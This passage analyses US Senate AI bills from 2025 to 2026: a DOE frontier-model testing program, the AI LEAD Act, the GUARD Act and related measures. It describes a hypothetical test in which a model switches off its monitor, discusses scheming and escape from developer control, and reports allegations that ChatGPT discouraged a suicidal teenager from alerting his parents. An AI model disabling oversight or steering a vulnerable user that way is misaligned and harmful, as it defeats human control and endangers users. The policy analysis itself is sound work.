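The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the program. It would offer standardized, classified tests and employ red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red teams would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Where feasible, the department would also arrange blind evaluations and assessments by independent third parties. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

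The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to automatically monitor AI chips and cloud computing. It would also suggest any changes to the government that oversight might need, such as a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

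The bill also mentions nationalization, meaning government ownership of AI companies or their models. It does so in the list of the program's activities, not in the requirements for the oversight plan. The department would have to draw up options for government control, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to stop or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise".

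Congress would have to pass another law before the government could nationalize anything under these options. But the department might have to start work on them before AI surpasses people, because the bill's definition of "superintelligence" includes a system that only matches people at most mental tasks, if it can also work alone for long periods and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Antimonopolists would have mixed feelings about nationalization, since it would end private control of the most powerful models by giving the government a monopoly.

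### What counts as an adverse incident

The department would test for "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, weaponization, deception (which the bill calls "scheming behavior") and threats to critical infrastructure such as the power grid. They also include the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. An attempt to cause any of these also counts.

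The bill's safety categories are very broad. It counts a system as out of control if it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". That covers both an agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks a hospital's computers and a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use Spanish. The bill does not require testers to consider how much harm an incident would do. Every current model sometimes disobeys instructions, so without its own scale of severity, the department would have to record an "incident" as nearly certain for all of them. California's SB 53 avoids this problem because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

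A model's effect on competition is hard to test for a different reason. It depends mostly on who owns the model, what the owner charges and which rivals can get access. A red team can test for loss of control by giving a model a task, ordering it to stop and seeing whether it stops. But at the July 2023 hearing, for example, Hawley asked whether Google would build Claude into its search engine, a question that testing Claude could not have answered.

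Some effects on competition do depend on a model's behavior. Economists have found in simulations that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being instructed to collude. The department could test whether AI agents selling goods for competing shops do the same. It could also measure which occupations' tasks a model can perform, as a rough guide to its effect on jobs. The bill joins civil liberties, competition and labor markets with "and", so on a literal reading an incident would count only if it eroded all three.

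Even a clear finding that a model threatened competition would not require its developer to do anything, such as change a contract, open its technology to rivals or sell a subsidiary. The bill would also leave antitrust law unchanged and give the department and injured competitors no new right to sue. The developer would see the finding in its report, and Congress might see it in the oversight plan, which has to evaluate whether AI systems could "threaten economic competition (including in labor markets)" and offer options for dealing with urgent dangers. The bill therefore provides for measuring threats to competition, and Congress might later legislate to address them.

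A finding of scheming or loss of control would not require the developer to fix anything either. But testers know much more about how to look for those behaviors. The plan's list of trends to analyze also includes weaponization, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and the automation of AI development, but not market power.

The senators said little about competition when they announced the bill. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a press release from Senator Hawley's office, Hawley accused "Big Tech companies" of letting AI's risks grow "unchecked and underreported". He said national security, civil liberties and labor protections were at stake, while Blumenthal named infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Hostility to Big Tech gave them a reason to distrust the companies' own tests, so the bill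 would bring in government testers, but it would not make the companies smaller.

### One model from training to release

Suppose the bill's program is running and a company begins a 90-day training run that will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At a steady pace, the run passes 10²⁶ on day 30. The bill counts anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system as a developer, which suggests that the company's duties begin on day 1. But the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the company could argue that it had no duties before day 30.

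Either way, the department can request the code, data and weights long before the release. When training ends, the department's red team searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Independent evaluators run further tests. In one, the model works on 100 tasks while a separate program monitors it, and the model switches the monitor off in 4 of them. The department describes this in its formal report and recommends that the company keep the model in a restricted environment.

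The company can ignore the recommendation and release a model that did badly in the tests without penalty. The ban on deployment requires only that the company take part in the program and supply everything the department requests, which it has done. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" before release, but the bill as introduced in the Senate contains no such criteria.

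Because the bill does not define "participate", an alarmed official at the department might try to prolong the ban by ordering more rounds of testing and insisting that the company was not in compliance until it had completed them. If the company sued, it would have a good chance of winning, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. But a developer may hesitate to sue the department that will also test its next model.

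The ban would not prevent the company from using the model itself, because internal use is not deployment. This is a significant gap for AI safety, since leading developers have models they have not released, and a model could escape its developer's control during internal research. The department could still test such a model, because the company's duty to take part does not depend on a release, and it could seek fines if the company refused.

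If the company withholds the weights and releases the model anyway, the minimum fine after 90 days of unlawful deployment is 90 × $1 million, or $90 million. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November report in The Next Web, so the fine would be 0.9 percent of that quarter's revenue.

At the minimum rate, a leading company could treat the fine as a fee for skipping the tests. The self-preferencing bill of 2022 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of US revenue, or $500 million for a company with $5 billion in US sales over the same quarter. The testing bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be far higher than $90 million, but the bill contains no guidance on how to set it. A company that openly broke the law might also lose government customers, and the Justice Department could ask a judge to stop the deployment.

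A flat minimum daily fine hurts the smallest companies above the threshold most. A startup that had spent most of its money on a $140 million training run might not survive a $90 million fine.

### The threshold and the models below it

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the bill had been law, Anthropic could have released all of these models without taking part in the program.

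Anthropic did not publish which of its models were above the 10²⁶ threshold. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), estimated that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably above it, as was Opus 5.5. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it, and Opus 5.0 possibly was too. If these estimates are right, the bill would have covered Anthropic's most powerful models and missed several others that were near the frontier when they came out.

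Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or three times the threshold. An informed outsider can therefore easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and the bill would not require a company that claims to be below the threshold to prove it, so the department might not know whom to fine.

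When lawmakers began using compute thresholds, the number of operations used to train a model was a better guide to its ability than it is now. At the time of the EU's AI Act, pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. More pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Since then, developers have made models much more capable through methods such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after pretraining.

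Three versions of Claude Sonnet show how much the stages after pretraining matter. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. Counting the later stages would not bring the missing Claude models under the bill, however, because according to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figures already included those stages.

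It is harder to say whether the bill covers a model made by distillation. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model that it never releases, and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a small model on the large one's answers. The small model is below the threshold unless the count includes work on the large one. The bill defines computing power to include the resources used to run AI models, so a court might count the operations used to produce the answers. It seems less likely to count the operations used to train the large model.

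The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The president would have to sign the resolution, or Congress would have to override a veto. The resolution would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate because the bill does not exempt it from the filibuster. Most federal rules, by contrast, take effect unless Congress blocks them.

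This arrangement keeps an agency from extending its own reach, which a senator worried about regulators might value. It also leaves a technical definition dependent on a legislature that has passed almost no AI laws. The bill requires the oversight plan to propose ways of keeping up with "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency", but in the meantime the threshold would stay at 10²⁶.

The simplest remedy is to lower the training compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected the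 change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, which makes it hard to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden rivals.

Smaller firms would bear part of the burden of a lower threshold. By the earlier calculation, 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $14 million in 2025, which many startups and some universities could afford. The EU already uses that threshold, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. In separate projections, Epoch AI warned that any threshold will cover a large number of models unless it is raised over time.

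Anthropic's recommendation for large developers would limit the damage by considering the company's size as well as the model's. Another option is a threshold based on what models can do, which Altman favored in 2023. Kaplan proposed judging models by their final abilities, their skill at escaping monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI they perform, with outside evaluators able to see inside the laboratories. The senators' bill has no preliminary test. A workable compromise would be to require a short test at 10²⁵ and reserve the full program for models that did well enough to cause concern.

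### The arguments over testing

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped defeat the state-law moratorium in July, endorsed the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that if AI companies are right that their technology could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to "get serious about federal oversight", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. This argument uses the companies' own predictions and does not require Congress to decide whether they are correct, because the tests would provide evidence either way.

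Supporters can also point out that testing would otherwise be voluntary. In *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Biometric Update contrasted the bill's compulsory testing with the earlier patchwork of company commitments and agency guidance. A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when a test becomes inconvenient, or refuse to share the weights a tester needs.

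The Department of Energy has advantages as a tester because it oversees the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, which have supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances. A red team there could check whether a model gives accurate help with a nuclear weapon and keep the answer secret. The obvious alternative was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements. The center knows the AI industry better but has far less experience with weapons.

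The Energy Department is a much stranger choice for measuring AI's effects on civil liberties, labor markets or competition. The antitrust agencies and the Labor Department have the relevant economists, but the bill gives them no role. The Energy Department also had other priorities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had stressed innovation over safeguards and sought more energy and faster permits for data centers, as FedScoop noted in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. An Energy Secretary under pressure to speed up AI might be reluctant to run a program that could slow it down.

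Another weakness is that the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out, although frontier testing needs expensive chips and scarce specialists. Amodei, whose 2023 proposal the program resembles, had also asked for spending on the science of testing.

Developers have reason to worry about handing over their weights, because a thief who copies them gets the whole product of a training run and nobody can get the copy back. Government laboratories protect nuclear secrets, but each additional place that holds a model gives spies another target. The bill sets no specific rules on how the department must store weights, who may see them or when it must delete them. Testers could reduce the risk by running a model on the developer's own secure computers, which the bill allows, but the department can demand the weights if it considers them necessary.

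Secrecy also limits what the public would learn. The tests would be classified, the individual reports would go to developers, and the oversight plan would go to Congress. The bill requires no public version of any of them, although Hawley's office promised "real transparency" and Blumenthal said the program would give the public information it needed. Some results should stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could be dangerous. A short public summary of each model's results would carry much less risk.

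Critics disagree about whether the bill is too strong or too weak. *Review* called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because companies would have to supply information or pay fines, and predicted that it would grow into active regulation. That is partly the bill's purpose, since it requires the department to recommend permanent rules. For someone mainly worried about catastrophe, the larger problem is that the bill sets no pass mark. There is some justification for this, because nobody had a reliable score above which a model was safe, and a bad standard would be hard to remove from a statute. But the bill could have given the department a narrower power to delay a release for a fixed period after a severe result.

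As drafted, the bill could delay a safe model because of a testing backlog. It sets a deadline for creating the testing program but not for testing a model. The ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law, so a company with a finished model might have to wait up to 90 days for a program to join. Read strictly, the ban would also cover models above the threshold that are already on the market, because a company "provides access" to them every day. A short transition period and a time limit for each test would solve most of these problems.

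Developers of open models could comply with the program more easily than with the 2023 framework. The bill does not require them to monitor copies of a model after release, so Meta or any other publisher of weights could comply fully before posting them. But officials would learn less from testing an open model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The department would also have to test versions modified roughly as an attacker would modify them.

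The duty on anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system is a greater threat to small companies and researchers. A three-person startup might download a large open model, retrain it cheaply to read medical records and sell the result. If the change was substantial, the startup would become a covered developer and face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. The bill does not define a substantial change or exempt small firms. Most small firms fall outside the program because they cannot afford to train a frontier model, but those that modify someone else's model could still be covered.

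The bill could also be hard to enforce against foreign developers of open models. A Chinese developer that posted weights online might ignore a request from the Energy Department, and collecting the fine would be difficult. American companies could then probably run the untested model unmodified, while an American developer of a similar model would have to complete the program. The best open models in late 2026 were Chinese, so the problem has become more serious since the senators introduced the bill.

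### Fourteen months without a markup

The bill had one cosponsor, Blumenthal, when it went to committee. Although it gave the testing program to the Energy Department, it went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Cruz, was the senator most likely to oppose it.

Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026, becoming the second Republican to back the bill. She was also the first cosponsor from the 28-seat Commerce Committee, where she chaired a subcommittee. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but industry opposition might still stop it.

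In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to committee on September 29, 2025, as the latest action. Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote a year after introducing the bill. They had not got one by early December 2026.

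## 2025 and 2026: bills on liability, children, personal data and jobs

On the day Hawley introduced the testing bill with Blumenthal, he also joined Durbin in introducing the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. While the testing bill is meant to find dangerous models before their release, the AI LEAD Act would make developers pay after a model had hurt someone. Durbin said the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a press release from Hawley's office.

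Members of the group also wrote bills on personal data, layoffs, whistleblowers and electricity prices. Their GUARD Act would keep minors from using companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, partner or therapist. The Judiciary Committee passed it with no opposing votes while the testing bill was still in the Commerce Committee.

### The AI LEAD Act

The Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats AI systems as products and gives an injured person four ways to win a case against a developer.

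The first is negligent design. The injured person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. They must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". Design includes the choice of training data, the testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A company could not defend itself just by saying it never intended the model's behavior.

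A developer would also be liable for carelessly failing to warn of a danger that it knew about or should have foreseen. It would not have to warn of an obvious danger, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18. A developer that breaks an express warranty would be liable however careful it was. For example, if a company promises that its chatbot will never discuss sex with children, and the chatbot does, the company would have to pay for the resulting harm.

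The last route is strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The danger may arise from foreseeable misuse. The bill does not define a "defective condition" here, and it requires proof of an alternative design only for the negligence claim. Read literally, the bill makes strict liability easier to prove than negligence, so few plaintiffs would claim negligence. To decide what is defective, courts would probably use ordinary product liability rules, which often compare a design with a safer one.

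The bill puts less liability on deployers, the people and organizations that use an AI system or offer it to others. For example, a school that runs a tutoring chatbot built on OpenAI's model would be liable as a developer only if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a judge would have to dismiss the school from the case once OpenAI was in court and able to pay. If OpenAI was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the school would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money later.

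Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court. They would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause, and for children that period would not start until they turned 18. Companies could not use their terms of service to take these rights away, a provision that answers a complaint from a mother who testified to Hawley's subcommittee as Jane Doe in September 2025. She said that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had tried to force her into arbitration and cap its liability at $100.

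The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states adopt stronger protections. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an article by the law firm Leake & Andersson, describes it as a safety net of minimal protection, at a time when 38 states had enacted about 100 AI measures in a single year. The bill takes the opposite approach to the moratorium that Hawley had helped defeat three months earlier. Leaving state laws in place also undercuts the "certainty" that the sponsors' findings promise developers, because a company would face the new federal rules as well as the state ones.

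Another provision would apply the act to harms that occurred before it became law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned that this raises due process and fairness concerns. Congress can often create civil liability for past conduct if it does so clearly, but the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company more careful with a product it has already sold.

The endorsements that the Senate Judiciary Committee collected for the bill include those of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that sues technology companies. Both stood to gain clients from the bill, though they knew better than most how such cases fail. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), said that this bill and the testing bill would set back American AI and the economy. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still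 listed the bill as introduced at the end of August 2026, eleven months after it went to committee.

### What a family would have to prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT for months. His parents say it began as a homework tool, became his confidant and ended as a "suicide coach", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. They also say that when he wanted them to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT advised him against it. They sued OpenAI in a California court that August. OpenAI denies responsibility. It has said ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use.

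Without the AI LEAD Act, a family suing a chatbot company under product liability law first has to persuade a judge that the chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death to proceed, treating Character.AI's app as a product at least where her claims concerned its design. Other courts did not have to follow this early ruling by a trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

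If the Raines win that argument and show that the design caused the injury, California law may require the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states put the burden on the family.

Under the AI LEAD Act, ChatGPT would clearly be a product. To prove negligent design, the Raines could propose a version that ended conversations about suicide, referred the user to a crisis line and alerted the parents of a minor. OpenAI introduced parental controls a few weeks after the Raines sued. Courts generally don't let a jury treat a later improvement as proof of fault, but they can allow it as evidence that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes this.

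For the failure-to-warn claim, the family would need evidence that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger. The company acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but the family would have to show that it could have foreseen this earlier. Adam's age would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was obvious. Under strict liability, his parents would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and unreasonably dangerous, but not that anyone at OpenAI had been careless.

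All of these claims require proof of causation, with or without the bill. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the death. The Raines would have to show that the death was a foreseeable result of the way ChatGPT worked, and OpenAI could point to other causes in Adam's life. The chat logs would be unusually good evidence, because few product cases have a written record of every contact between the product and the victim. However, the logs also contain the referrals to help.

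The AI LEAD Act would also leave the company two other defenses, Section 230 and the First Amendment. The bill does not mention Section 230, the gap that the senators' 2023 immunity bill was supposed to close. Its findings say that it avoids "implicating expressive speech", but courts, not Congress, decide what the First Amendment protects. A claim that ChatGPT should have alerted a parent is fairly safe from the First Amendment defense, but a claim that it should never have written certain words is more vulnerable. The bill would help most in states whose courts still treat software as a service. In California, it would mainly spare a family an expensive preliminary dispute.

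### The GUARD Act

Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified alongside Jane Doe at the September 2025 hearing. On October 28, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act. Blumenthal made the same case against the companies that he had made about Instagram. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he told the committee when it approved the bill, according to remarks published by his office.

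The original bill would have required an account and proof of age to use almost any general chatbot. The committee replaced this text before approving the bill, and the version printed as the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would require accounts and age checks only for AI companions. A company would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the users proved that they were adults, and it would have to bar minors from companions. To check age, it could rely on an identity document or on age information from a bank, an app store or the maker of a device's operating system, but not on a birth date typed in by the user.

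All chatbots, including ordinary assistants, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human. They could not pose as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer, as Garcia said the chatbot did with her son.

The bill also creates two crimes. It would prohibit companies from offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexual conversations or pushes them toward suicide, self-harm or violence. According to Roll Call, the first version would have punished a company whose chatbot posed a risk of soliciting sexual conduct from minors. The committee removed that language but raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offense. The same maximum applies to each civil violation of the age-check and disclosure rules. If a court counted each child as a separate violation, a companion service that let in 1,000 minors could owe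 up to $250 million.

It is still unclear which chatbots count as companions. To meet the definition, a chatbot must simulate a lasting relationship or an "emotional interaction" with the user. It must also show persistent affection, take part in exchanges "involving emotional disclosures from the user", or keep up a persona and present itself as a character or sentient being. An app that offers a virtual girlfriend clearly qualifies. ChatGPT is harder to classify. It is sold as an assistant, but Adam Raine confided in it, and a prosecutor could argue that its sympathetic replies made it a companion. OpenAI could avoid the question by checking every user's age, or by making ChatGPT colder toward people in distress. Colder replies could easily harm some of the teenagers the bill is supposed to protect.

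The GUARD Act gained support quickly. It had four original cosponsors, and seven more senators had joined by December 10, 2025, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), another release from Hawley's office. By May 2026 it had 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans, compared with two for the testing bill.

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Parents watched the markup, according to Hawley's release, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Fox News reported that they testified, but committees do not take testimony at a markup. The same day, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026).

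Although the vote was unanimous, senators did not fully agree on the bill. Cruz voted for it and then asked for changes to the ban, according to Medill (2026), Northwestern University's student news service. Other members conceded that it would be hard to pass, according to Whitford (2026), in *US Senate AI bill would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use*. Grassley formally reported the bill on May 11, and it went onto the Senate calendar as number 406, which made it eligible for a floor vote. Hawley demanded a vote from Thune and threatened to force one. wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* listed no further action by mid-June.

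Milder proposals competed with Hawley's bill. About two days before the committee vote, Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a chatbot bill that would restrict companions only for children under 13, require no age verification and override conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*). On June 29 the House voted 267 to 117 for a wider package on children's online safety. It omitted the duty of care that several senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*), and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described the rival Senate measure as an obstacle. Cruz's committee then approved four bills on addictive design and chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A senator could therefore support protecting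 children from chatbots without supporting Hawley's bill.

### Age checks, speech and parents

A service cannot keep minors out without checking adults' ages too. Anyone who wanted to use a companion chatbot would have to give up anonymity to some company, and people often tell these chatbots things they would not tell anyone they know. The bill requires companies to encrypt age data, collect as little of it as possible and never sell it. But they may keep it for as long as they reasonably need it to comply, and stolen records can do lasting damage. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of which it held because of age checks.

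ITIF (2026), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that many age checks are easy for teenagers to evade and that the ban would probably fail in court because it restricts too much speech. Each side can cite a Supreme Court ruling. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The Texas law concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see, but most conversations with an AI companion are not sexual, so that ruling supports only part of the GUARD Act. Civil liberties groups have also called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

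The bill gives parents no way to consent to a child's use of a companion, which is odd for a measure that parents campaigned for. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also from ITIF, prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against specific documented harms. That approach would suit families in which the parents know what their child is doing. Hawley told Fox News that the bereaved parents had all been "engaged", and he answers such proposals by saying that the danger developed without their knowledge.

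Companies have also tried to shape narrower rules in the states. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were seeking definitions that would exempt some of their main products. It also described the case of Juliana, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots. An exemption for general assistants would make age checks less intrusive, but it would not help in a case like Adam Raine's.

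The committee's version also conflicts with antimonopoly politics. It lets a chatbot company rely on ages that Apple or Google has already verified through a device or an app store. This is probably better for privacy than sending an identity card to every startup, but it makes small developers more dependent on the two companies whose control of app stores Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn tried to weaken in 2021.

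### Data, jobs, whistleblowers and electricity

Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, introduced in July 2025, would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without their express prior consent, including to train AI. A successful plaintiff would receive their actual loss, three times the company's profit from the use, or $1,000, whichever was largest, and courts could add punitive damages. At $1,000 each, a million people would be owed $1 billion, so a developer would have to ask permission or leave their data out. The bill would give writers and artists a serious remedy, but it could also help the largest platforms, which can ask billions of existing users for consent, while a new developer has no users to ask. The bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee.

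The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would only require reporting. Every quarter, large companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and which jobs they had left unfilled. The department would publish the totals. The figures would depend on employers' own explanations, so a company might blame AI for cuts it was going to make anyway, or hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. Congress would still get better information than it can get from press releases.

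Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn among its first cosponsors. It would forbid companies from punishing employees who report a security weakness through which someone could steal AI technology, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees would not have to show that the company broke a law, which matters because few laws govern frontier AI. A fired worker could complain to the Labor Department and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Of all the bills in this group, it bears most directly on catastrophic risk, and it would cost an honest company almost nothing. William Saunders and Helen Toner had asked the senators for such protection in 2024.

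Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act of February 2026 would require large new data centers to get their power from sources separate from the public grid, and would give existing ones ten years to do the same. This would protect households from paying for power plants and lines that the data centers need. It would also make computing more expensive, and the largest companies could most easily afford to build their own generators.

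None of these four bills appears to have reached the Senate floor. A different bill, meant to shield consumers from data centers' energy costs, passed the House and reached the Senate floor. Senate Democrats blocked it in September 2026 because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

### Why present harms attracted more votes

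A senator can support the GUARD Act without believing any forecast about AI. Parents told the committee about deaths that had already happened, and senators could read the chat logs. Higher electricity bills are just as concrete. The case for the testing bill, by contrast, depends on what future models might do, and accepting it means deciding which experts to believe. The GUARD Act can also appeal to Republicans who generally dislike regulation, since they have long made exceptions to protect children.

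Some of the difference comes from procedure. The GUARD Act creates federal crimes, so it went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal both sit and Grassley was willing to hold a vote. The testing bill went to Cruz's committee. If the assignments had been reversed, the testing bill might have had a markup and the GUARD Act might have waited. Procedure doesn't explain everything, though, because the AI LEAD Act also belonged in Judiciary, which had not approved it by the end of August.

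Like the GUARD Act, the AI LEAD Act was presented by its sponsors as a response to teenagers' deaths, both in its findings and in the one-page summary *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. But it would expose nearly every developer to lawsuits, while the GUARD Act's toughest rules fall on a fairly small group of companion services. Sympathy for bereaved parents seems to have been enough to get the narrower GUARD Act through committee, but not to advance the AI LEAD Act. The reporting bill on jobs is also narrow, yet it advanced no further than the AI LEAD Act, so it is hard to argue that Congress was eager to act on every present harm.

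Progress on child safety could help or hinder efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. It may give senators experience of writing AI rules together, and it has led the public to doubt the companies' assurances. But it also lets supporters of preemption offer child safety protections in exchange for votes to block other state AI laws. Blackburn briefly accepted a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 once it exempted child safety, and Trump's executive order that December offered a similar exemption. If Congress protects children separately, fewer legislators may see a need to defend state laws on frontier models.

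### Can lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

Supporters of liability argue that a company decides how much to spend on safety partly by estimating what an accident will cost it, so it will spend too little if other people bear the cost. A developer that has to pay for a teenager's death will test its model longer, monitor conversations and keep records, and these practices could reveal that a model deceives its users or helps with weapons. Because the AI LEAD Act covers unexpected behaviors, it would give developers more reason to look for abilities they did not intend. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, so the public might learn of a danger that no regulator had asked about.

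How far this carries over depends on the remedy a company chooses. Better general control of a model's behavior in long conversations would probably make many kinds of misuse harder. A filter that detects words about suicide and displays a helpline number would satisfy some of the same plaintiffs, but it would not stop anyone from using the model to help build a biological weapon.

The incentive also weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer worth $500 billion has an expected loss of only $50 million, or 5 percent of that harm. A company that cared only about money would not spend $200 million on a precaution that halved the risk, because the precaution would save it an expected $25 million, even though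 it would save society $500 million.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way around this problem. When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something far worse, he would let juries award punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. He would also require developers to carry insurance. The AI LEAD Act does not explicitly do either. It provides for damages and "other compensation", and lets only the US attorney general seek civil penalties. It makes deployers liable in place of a bankrupt developer, which gives victims someone else to sue, but a deployer such as a hospital or school could not pay for a catastrophe either.

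Proving causation would also be harder than in the Raine case. If terrorists made a weapon with advice from three models, a textbook and a trained chemist, each developer could argue that the attack would have happened without its product. A system that escaped its developer's control might destroy the evidence. The AI LEAD Act's liability rules require harm to a claimant, so even a state attorney general could not use them to stop the release of a model that had not yet hurt anyone. The testing bill as drafted would not block the release either, but it would at least produce a warning.

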